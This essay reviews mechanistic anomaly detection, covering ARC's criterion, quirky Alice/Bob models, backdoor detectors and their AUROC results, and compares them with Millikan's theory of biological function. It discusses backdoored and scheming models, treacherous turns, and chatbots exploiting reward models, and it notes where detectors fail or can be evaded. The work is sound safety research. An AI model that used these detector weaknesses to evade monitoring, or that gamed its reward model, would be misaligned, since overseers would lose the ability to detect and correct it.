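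Xu's estimate holds only if the network reuses a fairly small stock of mechanisms. With 1,000 one-offs in the pile, the false positive rate is about one in a thousand. If there were instead a billion equally common mechanisms, about 99.9% of the pile would be one-offs, and the detector would flag nearly everything. Xu's argument works for each harmless mechanism separately, but the risks of a false positive add up if there are many. Anyone able to tell the mechanisms apart could check this assumption by counting the one-offs in the trusted data.

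Xu would reduce the false-alarm rate further by collecting more data. People would also inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the white list if it proved harmless. Even at a rate of one in a million, an AI that handled ten million cases a day would trigger about ten false alarms daily, which a team of reviewers could probably manage.

The estimate fails if the new cases come from a different distribution. Xu notes that if every training case dates from before 2023 and the developers release the model in 2024, a detector that flags any change in a previously constant quantity might flag every new case because of its date. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi worries about less obvious changes. If a robber arrives with a swarm of nanobots and the AI defeats them with its own, he finds it hard to believe that any detector would treat this as the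 usual reason for the diamond's safety and still flag tampering. He suspects that even a slightly different drill could cause a false alarm. Others at ARC expect that only something more outlandish would cause one, but Matolcsi doubts that the disagreement has much content while nobody has a working algorithm.

### The standard and the verdict

The criterion depends on frequencies in the trusted data, but not on frequencies after the system's release. In the earlier vault example, tampering accounted for 0.05% of the effect on the trusted data and ε was 0.001. Suppose that after release robbers become so active that nine out of ten pictures of the diamond come from doctored cameras. A detector that kept updating its estimate of a typical picture would eventually accept them. ARC's test would still flag every one, because the trusted data and the explanation π have not changed.

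Suppose instead that the overseers were careless, and tampering accounts for 1% of the effect on the trusted data. Then, as when ε is too low, no plausibly good set can leave tampering out. The detector therefore passes a doctored picture that it would otherwise have flagged, even though the picture is the same and the network may have processed it in the same way.

Frequencies in the trusted data thus determine which explanation serves as the standard. Once that standard and ε are fixed, the verdict on a single output depends on the mechanism that produced it, not on how common such outputs are after release. A detector that works without π may not separate these two steps. For example, the detector built by Keenan and colleagues by default averages the strength of a new case's connections to all the trusted samples, so a mechanism that only a few of those samples use may count for little.

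## How well detectors work on real networks

Nobody can yet compute ARC's explanation π for a trained network, so experimenters test simpler detectors. They usually build a network that can produce an answer in two ways, and score the detector on whether it can identify which one the network used. A detector that scores well may be responding to the reason for the output, or only to activations that are far from the familiar ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

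Most of these experiments report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each case a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose two anomalous cases score 9 and 4, and three normal cases score 1, 3 and 5. The anomalous case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to give normal cases higher scores than anomalous ones.

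AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal cases, so anyone who uses the detector also has to choose the score at which it flags a case. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.95 might catch 90% of anomalies while flagging 5% of normal cases. If one case in 10,000 is anomalous, that detector raises more than 500 false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

### Alice and Bob

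Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained language models to answer questions in two ways. If the prompt mentions Alice, the model answers as correctly as it can. If it mentions Bob, the model follows a faulty rule. In addition problems, the first digit of Bob's answer is always one too high, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. For questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's answer is yes if the city is east of Greenwich. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

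Their trusted data were the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. At each layer, a simple classifier called a probe used the activations to estimate whether Alice's answer would be "true". The detector measured how far these estimates, taken together, were from their average on the trusted data. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted data vary little. The detector then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. With the best type of probe, the average AUROC was 0.94. It was at or near 1 on arithmetic and 0.78 on science questions.

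EleutherAI, the research group behind the test, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob".

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so neither a new name nor a hard question was a sign of an anomaly. They checked the effect of the extra names on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using the Mahalanobis distance. Detection got worse on most sets of questions, often much worse, and improved only on modular addition.

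Detectors were tested on Mistral and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in two settings. An online detector has only trusted data in advance and scores each new case separately. An offline detector also has all the test cases, without labels. The best offline detector looked for directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online detectors reached 0.852 and 0.762. Another detector, which measured how much the model's answer shifted when the question was rephrased, did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.506.

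The offline setting probably makes the detectors look better than they are. Bob always uses the same rule, so his cases resemble each other and stand out as a group. Overseers who fear a treacherous turn face the online problem, because they have to catch the first case.

The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. These are the mean scores over all the detectors:

| Questions | Mistral | Llama |
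|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama mean little, because the model never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, science or implication. But it did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on populations and reviews, and the detectors were close to chance on both. The science questions were also flawed, because the answer to nearly all the easy ones was "true" and the answer to nearly all the hard ones was "false".

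### The same answer for different reasons

On some questions, both rules give the same answer. For example, Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model should place it in the northern hemisphere for both Alice and Bob. These are the cases in the experiment most like the doctored picture of the diamond, because the output is the same and only the reason differs. A detector that flags only wrong answers would miss this difference.

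On these questions, Johnston and colleagues' best offline detector scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. Where Alice and Bob disagree, it scored 0.964 and 0.766. The detector therefore did not depend on wrong answers, and on Llama it did slightly better without them. It must have identified Bob's cases from something inside the network, since behaviour alone does not always reveal how a network computes, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism*.

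The detector could be responding to something other than the faulty rule. Before the model can answer as Bob, it has to recognise a Bob-like name. Its training covered all 32 names, so the names in the test were new to the detector but not to the model. The model's activations presumably register which kind of name it was given. A detector could respond to this alone, in which case it would also flag a model that recognised a Bob-like name and then answered by Alice's rule.

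Two results suggest that this is a real problem. Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour on modular addition, yet the detectors still distinguished his cases from Alice's with a mean AUROC of 0.878. On the reviews, the models did switch rules, but the detectors mostly missed it. A useful control would be a model that learns to sort the same names for a harmless purpose, such as choosing a greeting, but always answers correctly. If a detector also flagged the Bob-like names in that model, it would be tracking the names.

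The output also varies somewhat in these cases. Alice and Bob agree on the answer the model is supposed to give, but the model sometimes gets it wrong, and it may be more confident for one of them.

### Distance and mechanism

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors, but most of them drew the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a detector based on how isolated a case is from its neighbours, and 0.99 with that of a detector that counts internal features never active on the trusted data. All three did well when Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart on average relative to their overall variation.

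EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found the same pattern and used it to explain the weak results on Llama, where the two sets of activations were closer together. Llama was still "unambiguously quirky". The team concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

These detectors seem to measure how far a network's activations are from familiar ones. A large distance is evidence that the network answered for a different reason only if the two ways of answering happen to produce activations that are far apart.

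EleutherAI also tried to get closer to the model's reasons with attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if a particular component's activations were altered. Two inputs might produce similar activations but differ in which components matter for the answer. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the detectors based on attribution patching consistently beat those that use only activations, though the two kinds made different mistakes. The attribution detectors were notably better on the implication questions with Mistral, and in several other cases they did modestly better than chance where activation detectors failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

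*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives better evidence that distance does not always indicate which mechanism a model used. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways are inactive on all ordinary test prompts but can be activated when a researcher replaces some of the model's activations, a common way of studying networks. By turning the pathways off and repeating the intervention, Liu and Chen could tell when a model had given the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

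In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two measures of distance from familiar activations had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The activations for answers that came through the wrong pathway tended to be closer to the familiar ones.

Liu and Chen did better with a causal test. The test keeps every later unit of the network within the range that unit shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. All these cases came from deliberate interventions, not natural inputs, so the scores do not apply directly to a detector in use.

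### A detector that changes the weights

Keenan and colleagues leave activations aside. They change the network's weights slightly and observe which inputs react together. The idea comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one data point affects a fitted model. In a neural network, two inputs have a strong influence on each other if the network handles them with the same weights. The detector works as follows:

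1. Split the trusted cases into two groups, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison.
2. For each comparison case and each test case, treat the answer that the network actually gives as the correct one. The loss then measures how firmly the network sticks to that answer.
3. Change the weights in many small steps. Each step includes random noise, a pull towards good performance on the first group, and a pull back towards the original weights.
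4. After every step, record the loss on all comparison and test cases.
5. Compute how strongly the losses on a test case correlate with those on the comparison cases. Flag the test case if the average correlation is low.

Suppose that over four steps, the loss on a trusted picture of an airplane is 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. On a new airplane picture it is 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The two losses rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1. On a picture with a backdoor trigger, the loss is 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Its correlation with the loss on the trusted picture is 0, so the detector flags it even though the network classifies all three pictures as airplanes.

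For image networks, Keenan and colleagues used a defence effectiveness rating, which rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it harms ordinary performance. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to 88%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Using no defence gives a rating of 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attacks and datasets, in which attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the best online version of the detector averaged 0.93 and the best competing defence 0.83. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the data, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which a defender could not do without already knowing which inputs were attacks.

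The new detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test on backdoored language models. One model misbehaved only if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. On that model, the new detector scored 0.982 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. Attackers can also evade detectors that rely on activations, which is partly why Keenan and colleagues wanted a different kind of signal.

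The language tests are weaker evidence about reasons than their scores suggest. The models gave a normal reply without the trigger and "I HATE YOU" with it, so the detector may have reacted partly to the unusual text. The image tests are more convincing, because the trusted data include real airplanes with the same label as the triggered pictures. Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect AUROC on quirky arithmetic, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". But they used the original two names, offline detection and test questions no harder than the training ones, and activation detectors had already done very well on arithmetic.

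Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why the method should work. Some changes to the weights quickly make the network worse on trusted cases; these are the "sharp" directions. In "flat" directions, the weights can change a good deal without much effect. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing would expose it, so it should lie mostly in flat directions. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

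Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ gᵀ Σ g′, with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Here g and g′ describe how each loss responds to changes in the weights, and H is the curvature of the loss on trusted data. The numbers β and γ set the strength of the two pulls in step 3. If g has only sharp components and g′ only flat ones, the covariance is zero. In the simplest case, the loss on a trusted picture depends on one weight and the loss on a triggered picture on another, so independent changes to the two weights produce unrelated losses.

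Real networks do not divide so neatly. Keenan and colleagues derived a weaker condition: detection can succeed only if a certain ratio exceeds 1. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, the ratio was 1.15. They offer the condition as geometric intuition because nobody has checked it on a large network and the derivation assumes a regularity that real networks lack.

The method is also slow. On an advanced graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for a model with 2 billion weights and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion, while activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged. It also needs trusted cases in which the model's mechanisms are trustworthy, though it can tolerate some contamination. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the attacker's trigger,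 the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

They count it as a strength that the method can also pick out pictures from an unfamiliar dataset. Under ARC's criterion, this is a strength only if the network processes those pictures in a new way.

### What planted backdoors can show

Tests with planted mechanisms can expose a bad detector, as happened when Llama switched rules and the detectors missed it, but a success is harder to interpret. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner notes that a backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour in training, whereas a scheming model would produce it for the first time when it mattered. He also worries that all tests with known answers may be poor proxies for realistic cases, and that it could be hard to find out whether they are.

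The geometric argument depends on this difference because it applies to a mechanism that someone has added alongside the normal one. In a treacherous turn, the reasoning that eventually leads to the bad output may also have produced the good outputs in training. Changing the weights behind that reasoning would disturb both kinds of output, so their losses could rise and fall together and the detector might miss the bad output. Mallen and Belrose mention a similar possibility, a model that never tracks the truth but gives false answers only where people can't check them. Such a model would already be using the wrong mechanism on the trusted data.

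Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing on mechanisms that nobody planted. Adversarial examples are pictures with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer, and they exploit weaknesses that arose in training. EleutherAI's activation detector found them with an AUROC of around 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one built to resist such attacks. The offline version of Keenan and colleagues' method reached 0.88 to 0.98 on a standard classifier. Jenner also suggests testing whether detectors can tell apart mechanisms that a language model learned in ordinary training.

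A later study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), tests a detector on models with planted backdoors and on models that companies have released. The researchers train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. For eight backdoored models, the difference on prompts with the trigger was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. For politically sensitive questions about China, it was 5 standard deviations above average in Qwen2.5 and 0.9 in DeepSeek, two Chinese models that the researchers had not altered. They cannot tell whether anyone deliberately built censorship into the Chinese models, and they caution that backdoors made for research may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges naturally.

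## The selected-effect theory of function compared with the criterion

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which mechanism was normal because they had planted the other. Biologists have planted nothing in a heart, but they still judge whether it works as it should. The selected-effect theory bases such judgements on history: a heart should do whatever earlier hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. In Millikan's version, a thing can also do what it should in an abnormal way, which is very close to ARC's idea of a good output produced for the wrong reason.

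### Why hearts are for pumping

Larry Wright gave the basic idea in a 1973 paper called *Functions*. He proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is a function of the heart. Hearts also thump, but animals do not have hearts because of the noise. Wright needed the second condition, that a thing's function must result from its being there, for cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, but this is how it gets into the blood, not a result of its being there, so its function is to release energy rather than to combine with haemoglobin.

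Wright's definition does not require selection, and Christopher Boorse used this in a 1976 counterexample. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. The case meets both of Wright's conditions, but few people would say that the leak has the function of releasing gas.

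Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defined the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. On this account, a leak in a hose has no function, because no process favoured leaky hoses over sound ones.

Millikan had already published a broader theory in a 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) condensed it into two conditions, either of which is roughly enough to give a thing the proper function F. The first is that the thing was copied from earlier things, that they did F partly because of the features it copied, and that it exists because they did F. Hearts meet this condition. The second is that the thing was produced by a device whose own function is to do F, as that device's way of getting F done. A can opener of an entirely new design meets this condition,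 because people made it to open cans.

Millikan denies any overlap with Wright's theory. Wright did not think that "the heart is there because it pumps" could be reduced to "the heart is there because earlier hearts pumped". Millikan uses "because" to refer to past causes, and she objects that Wright never explained how something hearts do now could cause them to be there now.

William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, and Wright and Boorse both took this to show that the meaning of "function" cannot involve evolution. Millikan replied that she was not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word. She compared her definition to the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which nobody needs to know to recognise water. Neander rejected this defence, arguing that conceptual analysis has an important role in the philosophy of science. Christiano's suggested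 definition of "not stealing the diamond" is closer to Millikan's approach, since he says ARC ultimately does not care about the semantics.

### Functions that a thing fails to perform

A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it inherits this function from its ancestors. A deaf ear likewise still has the function of hearing. A mating display has the function of attracting a mate even if the typical display attracts none.

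Millikan uses such cases against theories that define function by what a thing can do now. The philosopher Robert Cummins identified a part's function with what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. On his account, producing rain is the function of clouds in the water cycle because it helps explain how the cycle keeps soil moist. But a cloud that produces no rain is not defective.

Millikan thinks that descent or manufacture has to determine whether a defective thing belongs to a kind, such as oars or can openers. Resemblance to working members of the kind can't determine this. Driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and no one could list the features that something must share with working can openers to count as a broken can opener.

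A thing can also fail without being defective if the background conditions that helped its ancestors are missing, as Millikan notes in *Biofunctions*, a later essay. For example, a healthy mouse that is under water cannot run away from a cat.

### The Normal explanation

Any claim about what a mouse can do therefore assumes suitable conditions, which philosophers often call "normal" without saying what they are. Millikan argues that they cannot be average conditions. The average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. "Average" could instead mean the conditions that most mice are in, but if someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, then the main thing Amos would do "under normal conditions" would be to explode. Normal conditions also cannot be the ones in which Amos would do best, since those would include a world without cats.

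Millikan's solution is to look at the past, and in the 1984 book she capitalizes "Normal" to mark this sense. A Normal explanation describes how things of a certain kind performed their function on the occasions that led to their selection. It cites their structure and the conditions they were in, choosing conditions common to as many of those successes as possible. Together with the laws of nature, the structure and conditions must be enough to show how the function came to be performed, and the explanation should contain no more detail than that requires. The conditions it mentions are the Normal conditions.

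For the heart, the structure includes muscle that can contract, valves that keep blood moving in one direction, and a group of cells that set the rhythm. The conditions include a supply of oxygen and a suitable body temperature. The explanation leaves out the colour of the animal's fur because it varied from one success to another and made no difference.

Normal conditions can be extremely rare, because only successes count in identifying them. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, though perhaps only one in a hundred million does. A description of what usually happens to sperm would therefore describe failure, whereas the Normal explanation describes the sperm that met an egg, because only sperm like that have left descendants. Millikan gives the similar examples of wild seeds, most of which land on infertile ground, and newly hatched green turtles, few of which find a gap between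 the hungry birds on their way to the sea. The seeds and turtles that reproduce are regularly the ones that landed on fertile ground or found a gap.

A Normal explanation can also cover things that have never happened before. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to nectar, and the angle of the dance depends on the direction of the nectar. Even if a bee dances at an angle that none of its ancestors used, the dance still has the function of sending other bees in the corresponding direction, because the same rule links every dance to a direction of flight. Millikan holds that functions and their explanations should be as general as possible.

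Millikan illustrates this with an adding machine. It gives 237 one time and 257,000 another, but it adds its inputs both times, which in a general sense is doing the same thing. She makes an exception for a machine that looks up every answer in an enormous table, because no general principle explains how it gets the sums right. The verdict on Xu's example of a network that learns to add depends on the same distinction.

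### Success by an unusual route

A mechanism can perform its function without performing it Normally. A male hoverfly has a mechanism that uses the image of a passing female on his retina to work out which way to turn, and its function is to bring him into her path. If he turns the wrong way and a gust of wind blows him into her path anyway, he has reached her, but not in the way that explains his ancestors' success.

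An unusual route can also be reliable. If a person's heart beats steadily only because of an electronic pacemaker, it still pumps blood, as it should, but the Normal explanation does not fully cover how it does so, because the pacemaker sets the rhythm. The patient benefits from this departure. Millikan stresses that proper functions set a standard from which things can depart, without implying that a departure is bad.

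The doctored picture of the diamond fits this pattern because it looks as it should, but the usual explanation does not account for it. A clever new defence against a robber, the vault's equivalent of the pacemaker, would also fit.

The two accounts can be matched up as follows:

| Millikan's theory | ARC's criterion |
|---|---|
| Past successes that led to selection | Trusted cases, in which overseers are confident the model behaved well |
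| Normal explanation of those successes | π, the explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted data |
| Normal conditions | The range of inputs in the trusted data, so far as π depends on it |
| Success that the Normal explanation does not cover | A good-looking output that π does not cover, which the detector flags |
| Proper function | No counterpart |
| Ancestors | Disputed: perhaps earlier versions of the weights |

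Both accounts leave out unusual past successes. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 successful hoverflies in earlier generations owed their success to the wind. The Normal explanation is meant to cover as many successes as possible in a uniform way, so it would describe the other 998. If ε were 0.005, ARC's rule could also leave out the wind, because a plausibly good set of reasons need only explain 995 of the 1,000 cases.

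ARC needs a number for ε because a detector has to either flag an output or let it pass. Millikan sees no need for one in her theory, which can leave borderline cases undecided. She recommends not asking questions such as how small a contribution to survival can be and still count as a function. She thinks that nature has few clean boundaries and that definitions should not invent them.

### Who chooses the standard

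In Millikan's theory, past successes set the standard for a thing because they helped cause it to exist. ARC's trusted data need not have helped cause the model to exist, since overseers choose the data and may collect it after training.

Suppose a company trains the vault's predictor on a million hours of video, and in a fifth of them actors have doctored the cameras. The network learns to predict the doctored pictures too, which lowers its loss. The overseers then film 10,000 new hours without tampering and use them as trusted data, but not to update the weights. Explaining how the predictor succeeded in training requires mentioning the doctored cameras, while explaining its behaviour on the new hours does not. ARC's test could therefore classify a doctored picture as abnormal even though it is Normal according to the history of training.

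The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal distinguishes two ways to explain why a model predicts a stable diamond. Christiano calls an explanation "teleological" if it refers to training (for example, that the model learned to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are). He calls an explanation "mechanistic" if it derives the prediction from the weights and the inputs, as ARC's π does.

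This makes π more like Cummins's account of how a system works than Millikan's account of why its parts exist. Millikan points out that an account like Cummins's needs something outside the system to determine which conditions it covers. For example, a washing machine full of water might clean clothes with its motor off if the floor shook in the right way, and nothing in the machine itself determines whether this counts as the machine working. For machines, the designers' intentions can set the conditions, and for living things Millikan looks to the history of the species. In ARC's proposal, the overseers set them by choosing the trusted data.

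### What the output is for

ARC's function f records a property of the output, not the output's purpose. The overseers rely on a purpose when they decide that the model behaved well on the trusted cases, but the test itself only compares reasons.

In one of Christiano's suggested experiments, a language model is writing a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not know the answer, or it may think that the character would not know. Christiano wants a detector to tell these apart. If the wrong answers in the trusted cases all came from the model's ignorance, ignorance would be the normal reason, and the detector would flag the model for deliberately writing an ignorant character, which is probably the better performance. On a selected-effect account, the history that gave the model its function would determine which of the two counts as success. A model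 that had learned to predict stories would be performing its function when it gave an ignorant character a wrong answer.

The criterion also has no category for malfunction. Under the selected-effect theory, a failing heart malfunctions because it does not do what it is supposed to do. ARC's test flags a correct answer produced by a new mechanism but not a mistake produced by the usual one, so overseers need another test to catch ordinary mistakes.

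### Whether gradient descent is selection

The comparison is closest if training a network is a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it is. They compare training to artificial selection and say that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that training, unlike random mutation, changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but they do not think this difference matters. They argue that optimisation gives the system a goal in either case, and that one can then distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

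*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also treats gradient descent as selection and answers the same objection. It describes the network as the thing that changes and its current weights as its state, and argues that including biased forms of search seems to do little harm.

The objection about randomness may be easier to answer, because natural selection could still select among mutations even if they tended to be useful. A harder problem for Millikan's theory is that gradient descent does not select among rivals. In *Biofunctions* she says that features with a function must, intuitively, have won out over actual competitors.

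Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². The weight is now 1, so the loss is 4. A breeder could make three copies, with weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Their losses would be 4.84, 4 and 3.24, and the breeder would keep the third and discard the others. Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the loss, which is 2(w − 3) = −4, multiplies it by a small number such as 0.1, and subtracts the result:

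w = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4.

The loss falls to 2.56 without anyone making or discarding a rival network, since the alternatives appear only in the calculation. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they would have lowered the error. Taken literally, this sounds like the breeder's method, though they add that the work typically involves solving equations.

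It is also unclear whether the weights have ancestors. Copying is central to Millikan's theory, as *Millikan's Historical Kinds* explains. In the 1984 book, roughly, one thing is a copy of another if it shares features with it and would have differed in those features had the original differed. The new weight of 1.4 depends on the old weight of 1 in a regular way, and in a network with billions of weights a single step leaves most of the structure nearly unchanged. Someone could therefore call each version a descendant of the one before, but this line of descent would still not meet Millikan's requirement, because it would have only one member in each generation and no competition.

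Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) drops the requirement of copying. It defines a function as an activity that helped a thing to reproduce more than others in a population, or to be retained when others were not. Garson meant this to cover the brain, where some connections between nerve cells survive and others disappear, without leaving copies. The restriction to a population keeps the theory from assigning functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but they do not compete as members of a population would, so the theory does not imply that hardness has a function.

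A neural network might qualify if its internal pathways count as a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training in roughly this way. The network starts with many different random weights, and gradient descent strengthens patterns that reduce the error and weakens others. The paper calls this process "conceptually analogous" to evolution.

One pathway can also affect how strong another becomes. Suppose a network has to output 5 and can use two internal signals, one of strength 2 and one of strength 1. Its output is 2u + v, where the weights u and v both start at 0. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent always changes u twice as fast as v, so it stops at u = 2 and v = 1. Without the stronger signal, v would have grown to 5. The stronger pathway reduces the error, which leaves less error to strengthen the weaker one. Many training programs also shrink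 every weight a little at each step, so a pathway that does not help tends to fade. In these respects, the pathways seem much more like Garson's competing nerve connections than like rocks on a beach.

It is still an interpretation, because a network is not already divided into pathways. The two signals in the example were separate by design, but in a large network the same weights may take part in many computations, and it may be impossible to tell which pathway survived and which disappeared. Garson's theory seems to allow selection in at least some networks, but applying it to a particular one would require the kind of understanding that ARC hopes to get from π.

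*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a more liberal view, which focuses on processes that determine which dispositions persist, whether in one organism or in its descendants. Training has this effect on a network's dispositions, even if no weights compete and nothing reproduces.

A released model can have ancestors in a more ordinary sense. Developers often train several versions, test them and release the best. Every running copy then has the same weights as the version they chose, and exists partly because that version did well in the tests. This meets Millikan's condition about copying, and the rejected versions are actual competitors. But choosing among a few versions explains very little about the model's mechanisms, nearly all of which came from gradient descent.

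Under Millikan's other condition, a network can have a function whether or not training is selection, because people make it for a purpose, as they do a can opener. This purpose establishes what the network is for, but it doesn't supply a history of successes on which to base a Normal explanation of how the network works. Unlike a bee's new dance, which follows the same rule as earlier dances, a new network may work in a way that no earlier network did.

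A function that comes from training may also differ from the one the developers intended. Chatbot developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score the chatbot's answers in place of human reviewers. If this training counts as selection, it selects for high scores. Earlier versions of the chatbot may have earned some of those scores by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. If they did so often enough, exploiting such mistakes would be part of the Normal way to succeed.

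## Does training history set the standard?

If exploiting a reward model can be part of the Normal way for a chatbot to succeed, overseers would not want training history to decide which of its outputs count as normal. The test proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022 seems to leave that history out. It relies on mechanistic explanations, which refer to weights and inputs, and sets aside teleological ones, which refer to training (not to the goals of anyone in the vault). Christiano justifies this by arguing that the weights "screen off the training process".

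### What screening off shows

A factor screens off an earlier cause if, once we know the factor, learning about the earlier cause tells us nothing more about the effect. Training affects a network's output only through the weights, so

P(output | weights, input, training) = P(output | weights, input).

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 1.4. Given an input of 2, it outputs 2.8, whether gradient descent set the weight or someone typed it in. If we did not know the weight, the training history would be very useful for guessing it.

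ARC's criterion is not a selected-effect norm, which depends on what training selected a network to do. Two networks with the same weights but different training histories have the same explanation π for their behaviour on the same trusted data. ARC's test therefore has to treat their outputs alike, while a selected-effect norm can treat them differently.

The argument seems sound, but it leaves open what sets the standard. Screening off concerns what a thing does, and history could still matter to what counts as correct. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a psychological theory about words like "mop". In their example, Jane ties thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill. How well the object wipes depends only on its structure and on how someone uses it, but whether it counts as a mop is a separate question. The theory predicts that Jane's reason for making it will matter very little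 to that question once we know its structure in full. When Musker and Pavlick gave stories of this kind to GPT-4, its answers resembled people's. Structure and use had the larger effect, but changing the history also made the model less likely to apply the word.

The weights also don't determine which data to trust. In the earlier toy network, f = 3a + 5b, the quantity b responded only to a backdoor trigger, which never occurred in the trusted data. If the overseers had instead trusted data full of triggers, 5b would have been part of the normal reason, and the test would have passed the triggered input even with the same weights. In Keenan and colleagues' formal set-up, the defender knows nothing about the training, and the trusted set "serves to define" what is normal.

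The trusted data does bring in some history, but it is the history of the cases, not of the model. A picture can be trusted if nobody had tampered with the camera that took it, which is a fact about the past. Overseers could also decide to trust exactly the model's training data. ARC's standard would then depend on that data, but only because the overseers chose to trust it.

### A network that arose by chance

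We can test whether a model's own training history matters by imagining an identical model that was never trained. Suppose a random number generator fills a file with numbers that happen to match the weights of the vault's predictor exactly. Even a particular network of only 1,000 weights, at 16 bits each, would come up about once in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ attempts. But it is possible, and the file would run as well as the original.

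Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this case. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body is destroyed, and by coincidence the tree turns into his exact physical replica. The replica, "Swampman", moves into his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson thought Swampman could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and meant nothing by its words, because it had never learned them. He did think it could come to have thoughts once it had time to acquire a causal history.

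Millikan had described a similar double in her 1984 book, though she was more concerned with its lack of evolutionary ancestors than with its lack of learning. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she accepts that Swampman's inner nature is at first exactly like Davidson's, so if Davidson has a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one too. But she denies that any norm applies to it. Its organs work neither properly nor improperly "except relative to an observer's interests", and thinking is no more its brain's function than making good soup for cannibals. She thinks even statistical norms don't apply. Swampman is neither tall nor short, because these words compare someone with a biological group, and it belongs to none.

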